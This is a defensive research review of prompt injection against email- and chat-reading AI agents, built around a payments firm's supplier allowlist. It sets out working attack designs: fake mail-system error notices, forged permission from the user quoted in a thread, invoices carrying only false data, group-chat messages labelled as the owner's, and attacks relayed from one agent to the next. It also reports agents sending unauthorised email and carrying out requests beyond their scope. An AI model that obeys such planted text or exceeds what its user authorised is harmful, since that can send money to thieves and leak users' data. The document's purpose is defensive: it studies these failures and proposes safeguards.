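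The attack finally worked when the researchers put the false number in two sets of meeting notes, an audit trail and a list of payees, and followed these with a casual reminder from the treasurer. The agent checked its sources, found that they agreed, and accepted the number.

This requires a much more powerful attacker than one who controls a single mailbox. It is also hard to reconcile with the benchmark's rule that the attacker controls only one route to the agent. An attacker who controls only a mailbox at supplier.example can't edit the payments firm's files, so an email with new bank details would conflict with the details on record.

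A genuine change of bank conflicts with the agent's records just as a fraudulent one does. An agent that rejects every conflicting request can never update its records, but a thief can supply a good explanation if the agent is willing to accept one. The thief may also be able to create some supporting records by email alone. If the agent keeps notes on its correspondence, the thief could mention a coming change of bank one month, and the agent's note of that message could then support the thief's request the next month.

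Requests that fit into work the agent was already doing succeeded more often than requests for something new. Phrasing also mattered, at least in three web-page cases that were otherwise nearly identical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when the page contained an instruction to update a record, but when the page contained only a claim that something didn't match, it accepted the claim and repeated it in a report to a vice president. Three cases are very few, but the finding is worrying for payments agents because an invoice consists almost entirely of statements the agent is supposed to accept and use.

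Longer conversations also made the agents easier to mislead. In eight finance cases, the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50% with 10 turns to 77.5% with 64 turns, and for GPT-5.1 from 75% to 95%. Most of the rise came in the first 40 turns.

### Mail from strangers

Two other studies tested emails from strangers, and their results suggest that the design of the attack matters at least as much as the apparent sender.

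In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran the OpenClaw agent on a real server with working email, chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a small balance. Of their 169 test cases, 50 used email. In these, the user asked the agent to check the five most recent emails and reply, and one email contained harmful instructions, such as to disable the firewall or send a summary of the inbox to an outsider. The instructions followed ten standard templates, including a fake approval trail and a fake policy update. They succeeded in 2% of the email cases with Claude Opus 4.6, 6% with Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, 12% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20% with GPT-5.3-Codex.

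*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher success rates with a different kind of email. The attacker also knew only the victim's address. The email imitated an error notice from the mail system and presented the harmful action as the fix, so that the agent would see it as a step towards finishing the user's task. The attack succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.5%) across six models and four agent frameworks. The rate was 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85% for DeepSeek V3.2.

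In the same setting, four simple templates meant to override the agent's instructions succeeded only 5% to 8% of the time, close to the LivePI figures for email. Removing only the fake error notice from the new attack cut its success rate to 23%.

Wu and colleagues then tested 63 working email-agent applications, using their own accounts and made-up data. They hijacked every application with each of six models, in fewer than two attempts on average. In 57 of the 63, the agent could act without asking the user to confirm. Four popular spam and phishing classifiers flagged at most 9% of the attack emails from the earlier trials.

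A stranger's fake error notice deceived Claude Sonnet 4.6 somewhat more often than a colleague's email did in Wei et al.'s benchmark. The two studies used different tasks and definitions of success, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But they do show that an attacker doesn't need a trusted sender's name to deceive an agent that reads mail from anyone.

This makes a sender allowlist more valuable as long as the listed senders haven't been compromised, because it keeps strangers' emails from reaching the model. But an attacker who takes over a listed sender could combine the trusted name with the fake error notice. Neither study measured how well that combination works.

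### Group messages that look like the user's own

The most successful attacks in LivePI came through group chats. Zhao and colleagues posted harmful requests in WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack groups that included the agent, and all 15 succeeded with all five models. The attacker's account had no special standing, and in a further check the attack worked from an account that had never paired with OpenClaw and couldn't message the agent privately.

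The cause was largely in the software. OpenClaw's default setting let any member of the group address the agent. The software also gave each group message the same label as the owner's instructions, so the models received the request as if the owner had sent it. It labeled email differently, as the output of a tool.

A list of permitted group members would keep strangers out, but messages from a listed member's hijacked chat account would still reach the model labeled as the user's instructions. Taking over a colleague's chat account may therefore give an attacker more influence over the agent than taking over their mailbox. The LivePI results are consistent with this but don't test it directly, because all of its email attacks came from outsiders.

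### Trusted senders who ask for too much

An agent can also fail when nobody has tried to deceive it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 300 scenarios in which a user tells the agent to handle one kind of request from a particular person, who then asks for something else. Some requests only slightly exceeded that permission, while others involved deleting data, impersonating someone or sending information out.

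In one version, the out-of-scope request came immediately. In another, it followed between one and ten ordinary requests from the same person.

| Model | Carried out the request with no history | Carried it out after ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests, so they hadn't simply become less willing to act. A record of ordinary requests seems to help an agent recognise an unusual one, although two of the models complied with malicious requests about a quarter of the time.

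The payments firm benefits from a long relationship with a supplier. A thief who takes over the supplier's mailbox can use its familiar name, but a request for another supplier's records would look out of place given the past messages. That history is little protection against a false invoice, because the supplier has always sent invoices. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also point out that someone who can shape the early exchanges can teach the agent to treat too wide a range of requests as normal.

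They then tested 100 scenarios in which a colleague asked the agent to do something the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and also to email an outside contact, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that any external communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

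One added sentence therefore had a large effect here, while the instruction to verify identities had no effect in Varonis's two worst cases. The most likely reason is that the agents had to apply different kinds of rule. An agent can tell whether an address is external by looking at it, but when told to be careful about identity, it must decide when an urgent request deserves an exception. Varonis's attacker was also trying to deceive the agent, unlike the colleague in these scenarios.

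### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's broader argument starts from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the parties share it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. For example, paying an invoice into a new account is appropriate only if the request came from the supplier rather than a thief. A prompt injection, in their account, supplies a false claim that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

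An agent could receive the same email in two situations. In one, the billing clerk at supplier.example writes to say that the company has changed banks. In the other, a thief with access to the clerk's mailbox sends it. Every check the agent can make gives the same result both times, so it has the same information and, however it decides, must make the change with the same probability, q. It wrongly carries out the thief's request with probability q and wrongly refuses the clerk's with probability 1 − q. These error rates add up to 1, and a more intelligent model can't reduce the total.

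This reasoning is sound, but it requires a pair of situations that the agent can't tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that such a pair always exists. Whether one does depends on the checks available to the agent. If someone at the firm phones the supplier on a number from the original contract, the supplier's answer will usually differ between the two situations. So the "always" in the title is too strong for an agent that can get this kind of help.

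They reply that an attacker can invent an unlimited variety of claims, while any check covers only some of them. This is a serious problem for a general assistant that might do almost anything for its user. It is less serious for the payments agent, because only a few of its powers could cause a large loss, and the firm needs to check only the claims that would lead the agent to use them.

Even when the agent can't tell the situations apart, the errors may have very different costs. Suppose a fraction f of such emails are fraudulent, each fraud costs L, and each refusal of an honest request costs c. The expected cost per email is

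f × q × L + (1 − f) × (1 − q) × c.

This cost is linear in q, so the cheapest policy is either always to act or always to refuse. If L is $123,000, the average loss from business email compromise in the FBI's figures, and a refusal costs $50 of a clerk's time (an invented figure), refusing is cheaper once more than about one in 2,500 of these emails is fraudulent. The impossibility result still holds, but for changes of bank details the firm can accept the harmless error of refusing genuine requests.

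In the paper's experiments, agents fell far short of this theoretical limit. In 150 scenarios, a user asked an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to read and summarise. An attacking model tried to write an email that would make the assistant send a reply. It had access to the assistant's system instructions, received feedback after each failure and could make up to 15 attempts in each of three separate series. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails not refined this way. Its first email worked 61.4% of the time.

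The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user giving permission and include it in the quoted part of the thread. The most effective emails also worked on models they hadn't been written for. Of these emails, 92.6% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4.

Ordinary code could check whether a quoted message from the user is forged by searching for it in the firm's own mail system, which holds the user's real messages. The 96.7% is therefore better evidence that agents don't currently make such checks than that the checks are impossible. When the attacking model wasn't allowed to forge permission and had to rely on persuasion, it rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate against GPT-5.2 was 79%, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure with caution because the attacker often broke the rule and claimed permission.

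Filters that look for suspicious wording don't help much with this kind of message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. Two versions of the Prompt Guard classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds of email apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claims of authority are normal in business emails, and the classifier can't check whether they're true.

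### Prompt-injection results for newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 and early 2026, and the companies' own tests show clear progress since then. According to an August 2026 update covered in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and other material succeeded in 2.9% to 3.8% of attempts against the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra, whose system card came out in September, handles harmful requests more safely in agentic settings, but this finding is about requests from users, such as for help with fraud, rather than instructions planted in their mail.

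Anthropic has reported progress against prompt injection itself. According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts at each case in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. No attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

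These headline figures combine many kinds of planted text, and none of them measures how often attacks succeed in email from a sender the agent has reason to trust, so they can't simply replace the 45% to 75% that Wei and colleagues found with older models. Much of the improvement may carry over, particularly for emails that contain obvious commands. But a thief who has taken over the clerk's mailbox may send only an invoice and a new account number. In tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all conventional injections but acted on about half of the attacks that used only false data.

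Training a model to resist prompt injection can fail to stop it from acting on ordinary requests in emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections. The user asked for a summary of some emails and did not authorise a reply. The original model still replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign replied to 88%. For emails without such a claim, the rates were 50% and 85%. On a separate set of 4,300 cruder injections, neither model sent anything. This is one older model and may not be typical, but the results show that a model can resist conventional injections and still take actions the user hasn't authorised.

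### Planted instructions in real use

Laboratory tests can't show how often criminals use these methods. Wei and colleagues cite a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on what they call the first confirmed indirect prompt injection in real use, in December 2025. The injected instructions were on web pages.

OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. In an internal test, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. The agent later scanned the inbox for a routine task and followed the email's hidden instructions.

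Wu and colleagues also hijacked working applications, not simulations. They notified 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the risk, but the flaws were still unfixed when the study came out. Criminals could therefore have used similar attacks without the victims knowing. If the payments agent sent money to a thief after reading a fraudulent email, the firm would probably report ordinary invoice fraud, and crime statistics wouldn't show that software, rather than a person, had read the message.

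### From one agent to the next

A hijacked agent can itself become a trusted sender. The firm's mail system sends and signs the payments agent's email, so a harmful message from the agent passes the recipient's SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks. Suppliers have good reason to allowlist the firm's domain, because their customer's orders and questions come from it. If a supplier uses an agent to answer customers, the message goes straight to another model under a name that has appeared in its input many times.

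Varonis warns that a compromised agent sends mail from a trusted company account, so its messages get past both technical filters and people's suspicions. The simplest remedy it suggests is to require human approval before an agent writes to a new address. This would prevent the agent from sending stolen data to a stranger, but not from attacking its regular correspondents, who are most likely to have it on their allowlists.

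Wu and colleagues provide the best measurement of the outgoing half of this process. In one of their four scenarios, the attack email told the agent to find a contact in the mailbox and send that person a phishing message. The agent sent the message in 81 of 120 trials (67.5%). The researchers controlled the recipient's account, and no second agent read the message, so the experiment stopped after one step.

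A self-spreading message would have to make each agent forward a copy of the attack. If every hijacked agent wrote to m other agents, and a share s of those passed the message on, the number of hijacked agents would grow if m × s was greater than 1. If s were 67.5%, two recipients each would be enough. At 2%, the lowest email rate in LivePI, each agent would have to reach more than 50 others. Both rates come from tests of a single step with a stranger's email, so they only illustrate how much the result depends on the model and the attack. In addition, many recipients would be people or agents running different software.

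Wei and colleagues summarise a less controlled experiment by Shapira and colleagues, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to subvert OpenClaw agents that had real Discord and ProtonMail accounts. The eleven case studies included unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another, but the experiment was exploratory and did not measure how often this happened.

An agent can also pass on an attack that had no effect on it. Suppose a thief at supplier.example sends the payments agent an email about a late delivery that contains malicious instructions. The agent ignores the instructions but forwards the email to the haulage company to ask where the goods are. The haulage company's agent now receives the thief's instructions in a properly signed message from the payments firm, even though the haulage company may never have listed supplier.example. Removing supplier.example from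 the payments firm's list would not remove the copy already in the haulage company's inbox.

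## How long a compromised entry stays on the list

A thief who takes over a supplier's domain or mailbox can keep writing to the payments agent until the firm stops trusting the sender. The exposure window runs from the compromise to that moment, including the days before anyone notices and the time the firm then takes to act.

### Estimating a year's losses

With an illustrative 1% yearly chance of compromise per entry, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gave the firm about a 39% chance of at least one compromise among its 50 entries. To estimate losses, the firm needs the expected number of compromises, which is n × p, or 0.5 a year. (This is more than 0.39 because some years have two or more.) The expected yearly loss is then roughly

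n × p × W × a × L,

where W is the exposure window in days, a is the number of harmful actions that one compromised sender can trigger each day, and L is the loss from each action.

Suppose the thief can trigger one payment a day and the software caps each payment at $2,000. With a window of 45 days, the expected loss is 50 × 0.01 × 45 × 1 × $2,000, or $45,000 a year. With a window of 5 days, it is $5,000. All these inputs are illustrative. If p were 10% instead of 1%, which the phishing study by Ho and colleagues makes plausible for stolen mailboxes, both results would be ten times as large.

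A compromised entry could plausibly stay on the list for 45 days. A supplier that gives its customers 30 days to pay may not ask about a missing payment until a week or two after it was due, and that call could be the first sign of the compromise.

The formula works only if losses build up steadily, which they do only because of the cap. At $2,000 a day, a thief would need 62 days to take $123,000, the average loss from business email compromise in the FBI's figures. Without a cap, the thief might take that much in one payment on the first day, and a shorter window would save very little.

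If suppliers that share a registrar or mail provider are compromised together, the expected loss stays the same but the loss in the worst year is much larger. If all 50 suppliers use one provider, and it has a 1% yearly chance of a breach that exposes every one of them, the expected loss with a 45-day window is still $45,000 a year. But the firm loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $4.5 million in the other, which it might not survive even if it could absorb the $90,000 loss from a single compromised supplier.

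### Whether the list is worth having

Anyone with an email account can write to an agent that has no allowlist. If the agent accepts only mail that comes from 50 listed domains and passes DMARC, an attacker usually has to compromise one of those domains first. In *Blocking Prompt Injection Before It Reaches Your LLM*, Muhammad describes how agent mailboxes from the email company Nylas filter messages. The mailbox can refuse a message while the sending server is still connected, so none of the text reaches the model. If a temporary fault prevents the mailbox from evaluating a blocking rule, it rejects the message and asks the sending server to try again later.

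Muhammad concedes that a listed customer's account can be compromised, and advises treating everything that gets through as untrusted. The main objection to allowlists is that people don't follow this advice. Once only known suppliers can write to the agent, a manager may decide the clerk no longer needs to look at the payments.

Microsoft prefers that customers report wrongly filtered mail to it instead of allowlisting the sender, partly because the spam filter's verdicts may improve while an allowlist entry continues to override them. It also tells customers never to allowlist their own domains or very common ones.

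The exposure model allows a rough comparison of the firm's exposure with and without the list. Suppose that without it, k attacks by strangers succeed each year, in addition to the 0.5 from compromised suppliers, and a clerk's checks end each one after 5 days. The firm is then exposed for (k + 0.5) × 5 days a year. If the firm adopts the list and drops the checks, strangers no longer get in, but a supplier compromise lasts 45 days, so the firm is exposed for 0.5 × 45, or 22.5, days a year.

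The two are equal when k is 4. If fewer than four attacks by strangers would have succeeded, the firm is worse off for adopting the list and relaxing. Four successes a year would take 200 hostile emails at the 2% success rate that Zhao and colleagues measured for the most resistant model they tested, but about six at the 73.5% that Wu and colleagues measured with a better-designed email.

If the firm adopts the list and keeps the clerk's checks, its exposure falls to 2.5 days a year, which is less than it would be without the list for any value of k. The argument about false assurance is therefore a good reason to keep the other checks, but it does little to justify letting strangers write to the agent.

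### Trust that outlasts a domain's owner

Nobody seems to have measured how many allowlist entries are out of date, but other systems that rely on domain names provide good evidence. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026) studied "zombies", their term for links that remain valid after the domain registration behind them has ended.

One of the systems is Maven Central, a public repository of Java software. A developer proves control of example.com once and can then publish software under the name com.example. Another is the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which connects domain names to cryptocurrency wallets. Its older method checks the domain once and records the link permanently on a blockchain, while its newer method checks the domain's signed DNS record every time someone uses the link. The third is the expiring certificates that websites use for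 encrypted connections.

| System | When it checks the domain | Share of links that are zombies |
|---|---|---|
| ENS, older method | Once | 24% |
| Maven Central | Once | 15% |
| Certificates for newly registered domains | When issued, with an expiry date | 2.7% |
| ENS, newer method | On every use | None, by design |

The median zombie was 3.5 years old at Maven Central and 1.9 years old in the older ENS system, where nobody had ever cleared one. For certificates, the median zombie lasted only 75 days, because most of the certificates were valid for just 90. The comparison is imperfect, since Maven Central has had about 20 years to accumulate zombies, whereas the certificate figures cover six months and only new domains.

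At Maven Central, 214 of the 4,053 zombie names with a known start date received new software versions after someone re-registered the domain. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues didn't establish whether any of this software was malicious. The company that runs the repository said in 2024 that it had disabled accounts tied to expired domains, but some of these versions were published as recently as 2026.

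The clerk's 50 entries resemble the links that are checked once. The firm's server runs a DMARC check on every message, but a new owner of the domain would pass it. ENS can catch a change because it compares the domain's present record with a particular wallet. An allowlist entry contains only the supplier's domain name, so the server has nothing to compare. For a check on every message to catch a new owner, the firm would have to store another fact about the supplier, such as the domain's registration date or the key that signs its mail.

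### Expiry dates and repeated approval

Certificates are the best-known example of trust that expires on a set date. *Stale TLS Certificates*, by Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, describes a certificate as a cached link between a domain and a key. That certificate could stay valid for up to 398 days, even if the facts behind it changed. The Internet Society's *Update Your Website Key to Reduce Website Impersonation* reports that a 90-day limit could eliminate up to 75% of cases where a third party is left with a valid key.

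Certificate issuers and browser makers have since agreed to go further. The schedule in *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) eventually cuts the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47, and the time for which an issuer can rely on an earlier check of who controls a domain from 398 days to 10. Software can renew a certificate automatically, but a firm renewing an allowlist entry usually needs a person to decide whether it is still dealing with the same supplier.

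Microsoft applies expiry dates to senders in its Tenant Allow/Block List, the method it most recommends for allowing a sender. The expiry rules differ by type of entry.

| Entry | When it expires |
|---|---|
| Allowed domain or address | 45 days after last use (the default), after 1 or 7 days, or on a date up to 30 days ahead |
| Allowed spoofed sender | Never |
| Allowed IP address | Can be set never to expire |
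| Allowed link for a phishing simulation | Can be set never to expire |
| Blocked domain or address | After 30 days (the default), on a date up to 90 days ahead, or never |

Microsoft's *Allow or block URLs using the Tenant Allow/Block List* gives 30 days as the default for allow entries, but its description of the menu gives 45 days.

"Last use" also has an unusual meaning. According to Microsoft's *Set-TenantAllowBlockListItems*, the last-use date changes when the filter encounters a sender that it considers bad but the entry allows. In *Automate Tenant Allow/Block List entries*, SehrishKhan (2024) gives the example of an entry that an administrator creates on 1 July. The filter judges the sender malicious until 29 July, then decides that it is clean. The software removes the entry 45 days later, on 12 September.

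This rule makes sense for a spam filter, because the entry disappears once the filter would deliver the mail anyway. It works badly after a compromise. If a thief takes over supplier.example and the filter starts to flag the mail, every flagged message restarts the 45 days, so the entry stays on the list as long as suspicious mail keeps arriving. The payments firm also can't copy the rule for its agent, because it would remove the entries of well-behaved suppliers and send their invoices back to the clerk.

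The permanent entries for spoofed senders are a further weakness, because they can outlive the contract with whichever company runs the sending infrastructure.

Expiry can also disrupt mail from honest senders. Bennett (2025), in *Avoid the Expiration Date of Allow entries in the tenant allow/block lists*, complained that every 45 days people at his company stopped receiving messages from DocuSign, the electronic-signature service, and he had to release the messages from quarantine and recreate the entry. The cause is unclear, since continued flagging should have kept the entry from expiring. Perhaps the filter stopped flagging DocuSign's messages for long enough that the entry expired, then started flagging them again.

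Bennett's routine would be risky for the payments firm. If the clerk renews an entry because a blocked message is waiting, a thief can prompt the renewal by sending an invoice. It would be safer for the clerk to renew entries based on the firm's current contracts and confirm each supplier by phone.

How much repeated approval helps depends on the quality of each review. Suppose the firm reviews every entry every T days, and each review has a chance c of catching a compromise. A compromise that begins at a random time waits T/2 days, on average, for the next review. The expected number of reviews that miss it is 1/c − 1, and each miss adds another T days. If nothing else reveals the compromise, the average window is

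W = T/2 + T × (1/c − 1) = T × (1/c − 1/2).

If the clerk reviews each entry every 45 days and always catches a compromise, a compromised entry stays on the list for an average of 22.5 days. If the clerk mostly clicks "renew" and each review catches only one compromise in ten, the average is about 428 days. With a yearly review that never misses a compromise, the average would be 183 days, and the clerk would do 50 reviews a year instead of about 400. The firm should therefore choose the shortest interval at which the clerk will still do the reviews properly.

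### Removing unused entries

Alt-N's *Configuration*, a help page for mail-security software, describes an option to delete allowlist entries that have gone unused for a chosen number of days. The option applies only to entries that the software created automatically when a user wrote to a new address. It would not remove the payments firm's 50 entries, because the clerk typed them in.

Old entries left in place can become dangerous years later. Infoblox describes a domain through which a marketing service delivered content to websites. The domain expired after a larger company bought the service, but major media sites still had links to it in their pages. The links returned nothing for years, and apparently nobody noticed. In February 2026 a criminal group registered the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware. A rule that removed unused domains would have removed those links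 long before then.

A deleted .com domain is normally out of service for about 35 days before anyone else can register it. If the payments firm removes an entry after 34 days without a message that passes DMARC, the entry should be gone before the domain has a new owner. A limit of 45 days is too long, because the old supplier might send its last invoice just before deletion, and the new owner could then email the firm on day 36 and restart the timer.

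A supplier that sends one invoice a month would just stay on the list, while one that invoices quarterly would need approval every time. That seems acceptable, since the clerk would handle only four invoices a year from each quarterly supplier. The limit doesn't help when a country's registry releases domains faster, or when the registration passes to a buyer without the domain being deleted.

### Checking for expired domains

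The firm can also check the domain's registration. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes how the Python software repository does this. Users there prove their identity partly through an email address, and in 2022 an attacker bought an expired domain and used it to take over a project.

PyPI first checked email domains in bulk in April 2025. Since June, it has withdrawn verification from an email address when the address's domain enters the redemption period, and it then refuses to send password resets there. PyPI runs the check daily and lists a 30-day interval between queries, presumably for each domain. Redemption and pending deletion together last 35 days, so a query every 30 days should reach each domain at least once before its release.

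PyPI had removed verification from about 1,800 addresses by 18 August 2025. An initial group of 1,500 appears to account for most of them, which would leave about 300 over the following ten weeks or so. Old entries had evidently built up for years before anyone checked. These figures are evidence that a check like this is practical on a large system, but they aren't enough to work out how many account takeovers it prevented, because PyPI doesn't report how many of the domains later went to new owners.

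The payments firm could make the same check for 50 domains every day with little effort. Removing an entry when its domain enters redemption doesn't affect genuine invoices, because the domain can't send authenticated mail at that point. The exposure window is then zero, because the entry is gone before a thief can register the name.

PyPI doesn't try to detect a domain that changes hands without expiring, and assumes that the parties to the transfer are acting together. That may be reasonable for a software project and its chosen successor, but the payments firm never agreed to trust whoever buys a supplier's domain.

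### Signs of a new owner

If the firm misses the expiry, it can still look for signs that someone else has taken over the domain. Infoblox calls a new creation date on a previously used domain one of the clearest signals of re-registration. The firm's software can look up this date in public registration data. If the creation date for supplier.example is later than the day the clerk listed it, the registration is new and the firm should remove the entry.

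Registries for generic endings must publish creation dates, but many country registries don't. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that registration data for Germany's .de omits creation dates and that Estonia's .ee has no server for the modern lookup protocol. The owner's name would be a more direct test, but privacy rules and proxy services hide most names.

Lever and colleagues designed Alembic, an algorithm that needs no registration data. It uses passive DNS data, which record the answers computers received when they looked up domain names. For any date, Alembic compares the seven nearest days of records before it with the seven nearest after it, and adds up three scores between 0 and 1.

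- **Hosting:** 1 minus the share of internet addresses common to both periods, out of all addresses seen in either. If a domain moves from addresses A and B to B and C, one of the three is common and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.
- **Traffic:** 1 minus the p-value of a statistical test that compares the number of lookups in the two periods. A clear change in traffic gives a score near 1.
- **Administration:** the average change in the domain's main name server and its administrator's email address, both of which appear in a DNS record called the SOA.

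The total runs from 0 to 3, and a change of owner is most likely on the dates with the highest totals. The idea is that a thief can buy a lapsed domain but can't easily get its old internet address and name servers too.

Lever and colleagues tested Alembic on 11,564 domains with 17,838 ownership changes known from archived registration records. Only 4,543 of the changes (25.5%) fell within a period with enough DNS data for Alembic to use, so it could not have found the rest. The test also doesn't provide a false-alarm rate, which matters because an honest supplier that moves to a new hosting company can get a high score. Real ownership changes may have become more likely to get low scores since 2016, because more domains now sit behind the same few hosting networks and a new owner could end up with some of the old addresses.

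Later work tries to separate routine changes from suspicious ones. The risk signals in *DomainDynamics* (2024) include how often a domain's certificates change and whether the newest one has a different issuer or subject from the one before.

Alembic is useful mainly for checking many domains, since registries often limit a user to fewer than 1,000 registration lookups a day. The payments firm needs only 50, so it can use registration data directly and add a few comparisons of its own. For each supplier it could store the name servers, the server that receives the domain's mail, and the keys that signed earlier invoices. The table shows which of these would usually change.

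| How control changes | Creation date | Name servers | Incoming mail server | Signing key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone registers the domain after deletion | Changes, if published | Usually change | Usually changes | Changes |
| The owner sells the domain before deletion | Same | Usually change | Usually changes | Usually changes |
| A hijacker replaces all the DNS records | Same | Usually change | Changes | Changes |
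| A hijacker adds one signing key | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| A thief steals a mailbox | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| A thief steals the supplier's bulk-mail account | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The signing key is the most sensitive signal, but it probably also causes the most false alarms, because well-run mail systems replace their keys from time to time. A new key is a good reason to send the next invoice to the clerk, while a new creation date for the domain justifies removing the entry immediately.

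The firm shouldn't restore an entry just because the new owner behaves well for a while. In Lever and colleagues' study, malware contacted one domain, clicky.info, within a week of its re-registration, but the average delay was 692 days for domains that were blacklisted only after they expired. The firm doesn't need to work out whether the new owner is honest, since it has no contract with them.

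A sale can also leave every signal unchanged, because someone who buys a whole supplier gets its domain, mail servers and signing keys in working order. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues mention a recent case in which someone bought a company that made widely used WordPress plugins and then released new versions with a backdoor. A stolen mailbox doesn't change the DNS either, so the exposure lasts until the supplier notices the intruder, a payment goes missing, or somebody at the firm checks with the supplier through another channel.

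### Revoking an entry and undoing its effects

In the certificate data, revocation was effective but rare. Issuers revoked only 4.3% of zombie certificates, and doing so cut the median revoked certificate's remaining life by 82 days, or 92%. Even when a domain had been re-registered, 88% of the certificates stayed valid until they expired.

If the real billing clerk at supplier.example phones to report that a thief has been in the mailbox for three weeks, the payments firm should block the sender first. Microsoft's *Manage allows and blocks in the Tenant Allow/Block List* explains that a block entry overrides an allow entry in the same list and should take effect within five minutes. The block also stops the firm's staff from sending mail to the blocked domain, which would keep the thief from getting more replies.

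A block entry expires after 30 days by default, while an allow entry can last 45 days from its last use. If nobody has deleted the allow entry, the sender may become trusted again when the block ends. Microsoft also notes that a block on a domain doesn't cover its subdomains unless the administrator adds a wildcard.

Blocking and deletion affect only new mail. An invoice that arrived ten minutes earlier may still be waiting for the agent, and a payment that the agent approved on Monday may be due to leave the bank on Friday. The software should therefore check the allowlist when a message arrives and again just before each action. The firm also has to cancel any payments that the bank has received but not yet made.

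Information the agent has stored can do damage after the entry is deleted. If the thief persuaded the agent to change the supplier's bank details two weeks ago, the firm's payment for the next genuine invoice will go to the thief, who no longer needs the mailbox. If the firm deletes the entry on day 5 but doesn't correct the bank details until day 45, the exposure window for payments to that supplier is 45 days. The agent may also have kept notes from the thief's emails, such as a standing instruction to treat certain invoices as urgent, and it may have forwarded the thief's text to other companies.

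To find all this, the firm needs a record of which message led to each payment, change and note. It should search from the date of the compromise, which may be weeks before the phone call. If nobody knows that date, the firm can search from the last time someone confirmed the supplier's details by phone. Once the supplier has recovered its mailbox, the clerk can approve a new entry after another call. If the supplier has lost the domain itself, the firm should list the supplier's new domain and keep the old one blocked without an expiry date.

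## Limiting what a listed sender can make the system do

A thief will sometimes control an address on the payments firm's allowlist without the firm knowing. It is safest to design the agent as if anyone writing from billing@supplier.example is hostile, and to ask what each measure still prevents. DMARC and the allowlist don't stop the thief, whose messages pass both checks, so the remaining option is to limit what a message from that address can make the agent do.

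### A scope for each sender

Listing one address instead of the whole domain makes it less likely that a stolen mailbox will be on the allowlist. If supplier.example has 40 mailboxes and a thief is equally likely to break into any of them, an entry for the billing address matches one stolen mailbox in 40. The real reduction is probably smaller, because thieves who want invoices paid prefer the billing clerk's mailbox, and the narrow entry doesn't help once they have it.

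A scope limits which requests a sender can trigger once it is on the allowlist. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same distinction between access and permission for logins, where a valid credential may let someone into a system without establishing which actions they are allowed to take there. The firm's policy for supplier.example could look like this:

| Request from billing@supplier.example | What the software does |
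|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | Pays the account on file if the invoice matches an open order and a delivery, up to $2,000 a day in total; the clerk releases anything above that |
| Say when an invoice will be paid | Answers from supplier.example's own records |
| Change bank details | Keeps the old details and opens a case for the clerk |
| Change the contact name, phone number or email address on file | Opens a case for the clerk |
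| Anything about another supplier | Refuses |
| Anything else | Sends the message to the clerk |

Most importantly, payments go only to the account on file. A thief can still send a false invoice for a real order, but the money goes to the real supplier. The supplier's phone number needs the same protection because the clerk will use it to check a change of bank details.

This policy protects less well against a dishonest supplier, because the account on file then belongs to the attacker. In that case the firm has to rely on checking invoices against orders and deliveries, as it would without an agent.

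### Rules in code and rules in the prompt

The firm could write this policy into the model's instructions, and some evidence suggests this would work. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, tested eight models on attacks that stretch what a user has authorised, using simulated versions of 24 business services such as Gmail and Salesforce. In one type of attack, the user told the agent to update only the description of a support ticket, and planted text asked it to change the priority too. The models complied at most 2% of the time. However, the main set of 215 scenarios contains only other attack types, so it's unclear how many cases this result is based on.

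*Concordat* (2026), which describes a way to restrict an agent's choice of tools during a conversation, is more pessimistic about prompts. It concludes that an agent follows a rule in a prompt until something pressures it to do otherwise, and that withholding a tool builds the rule into the interface.

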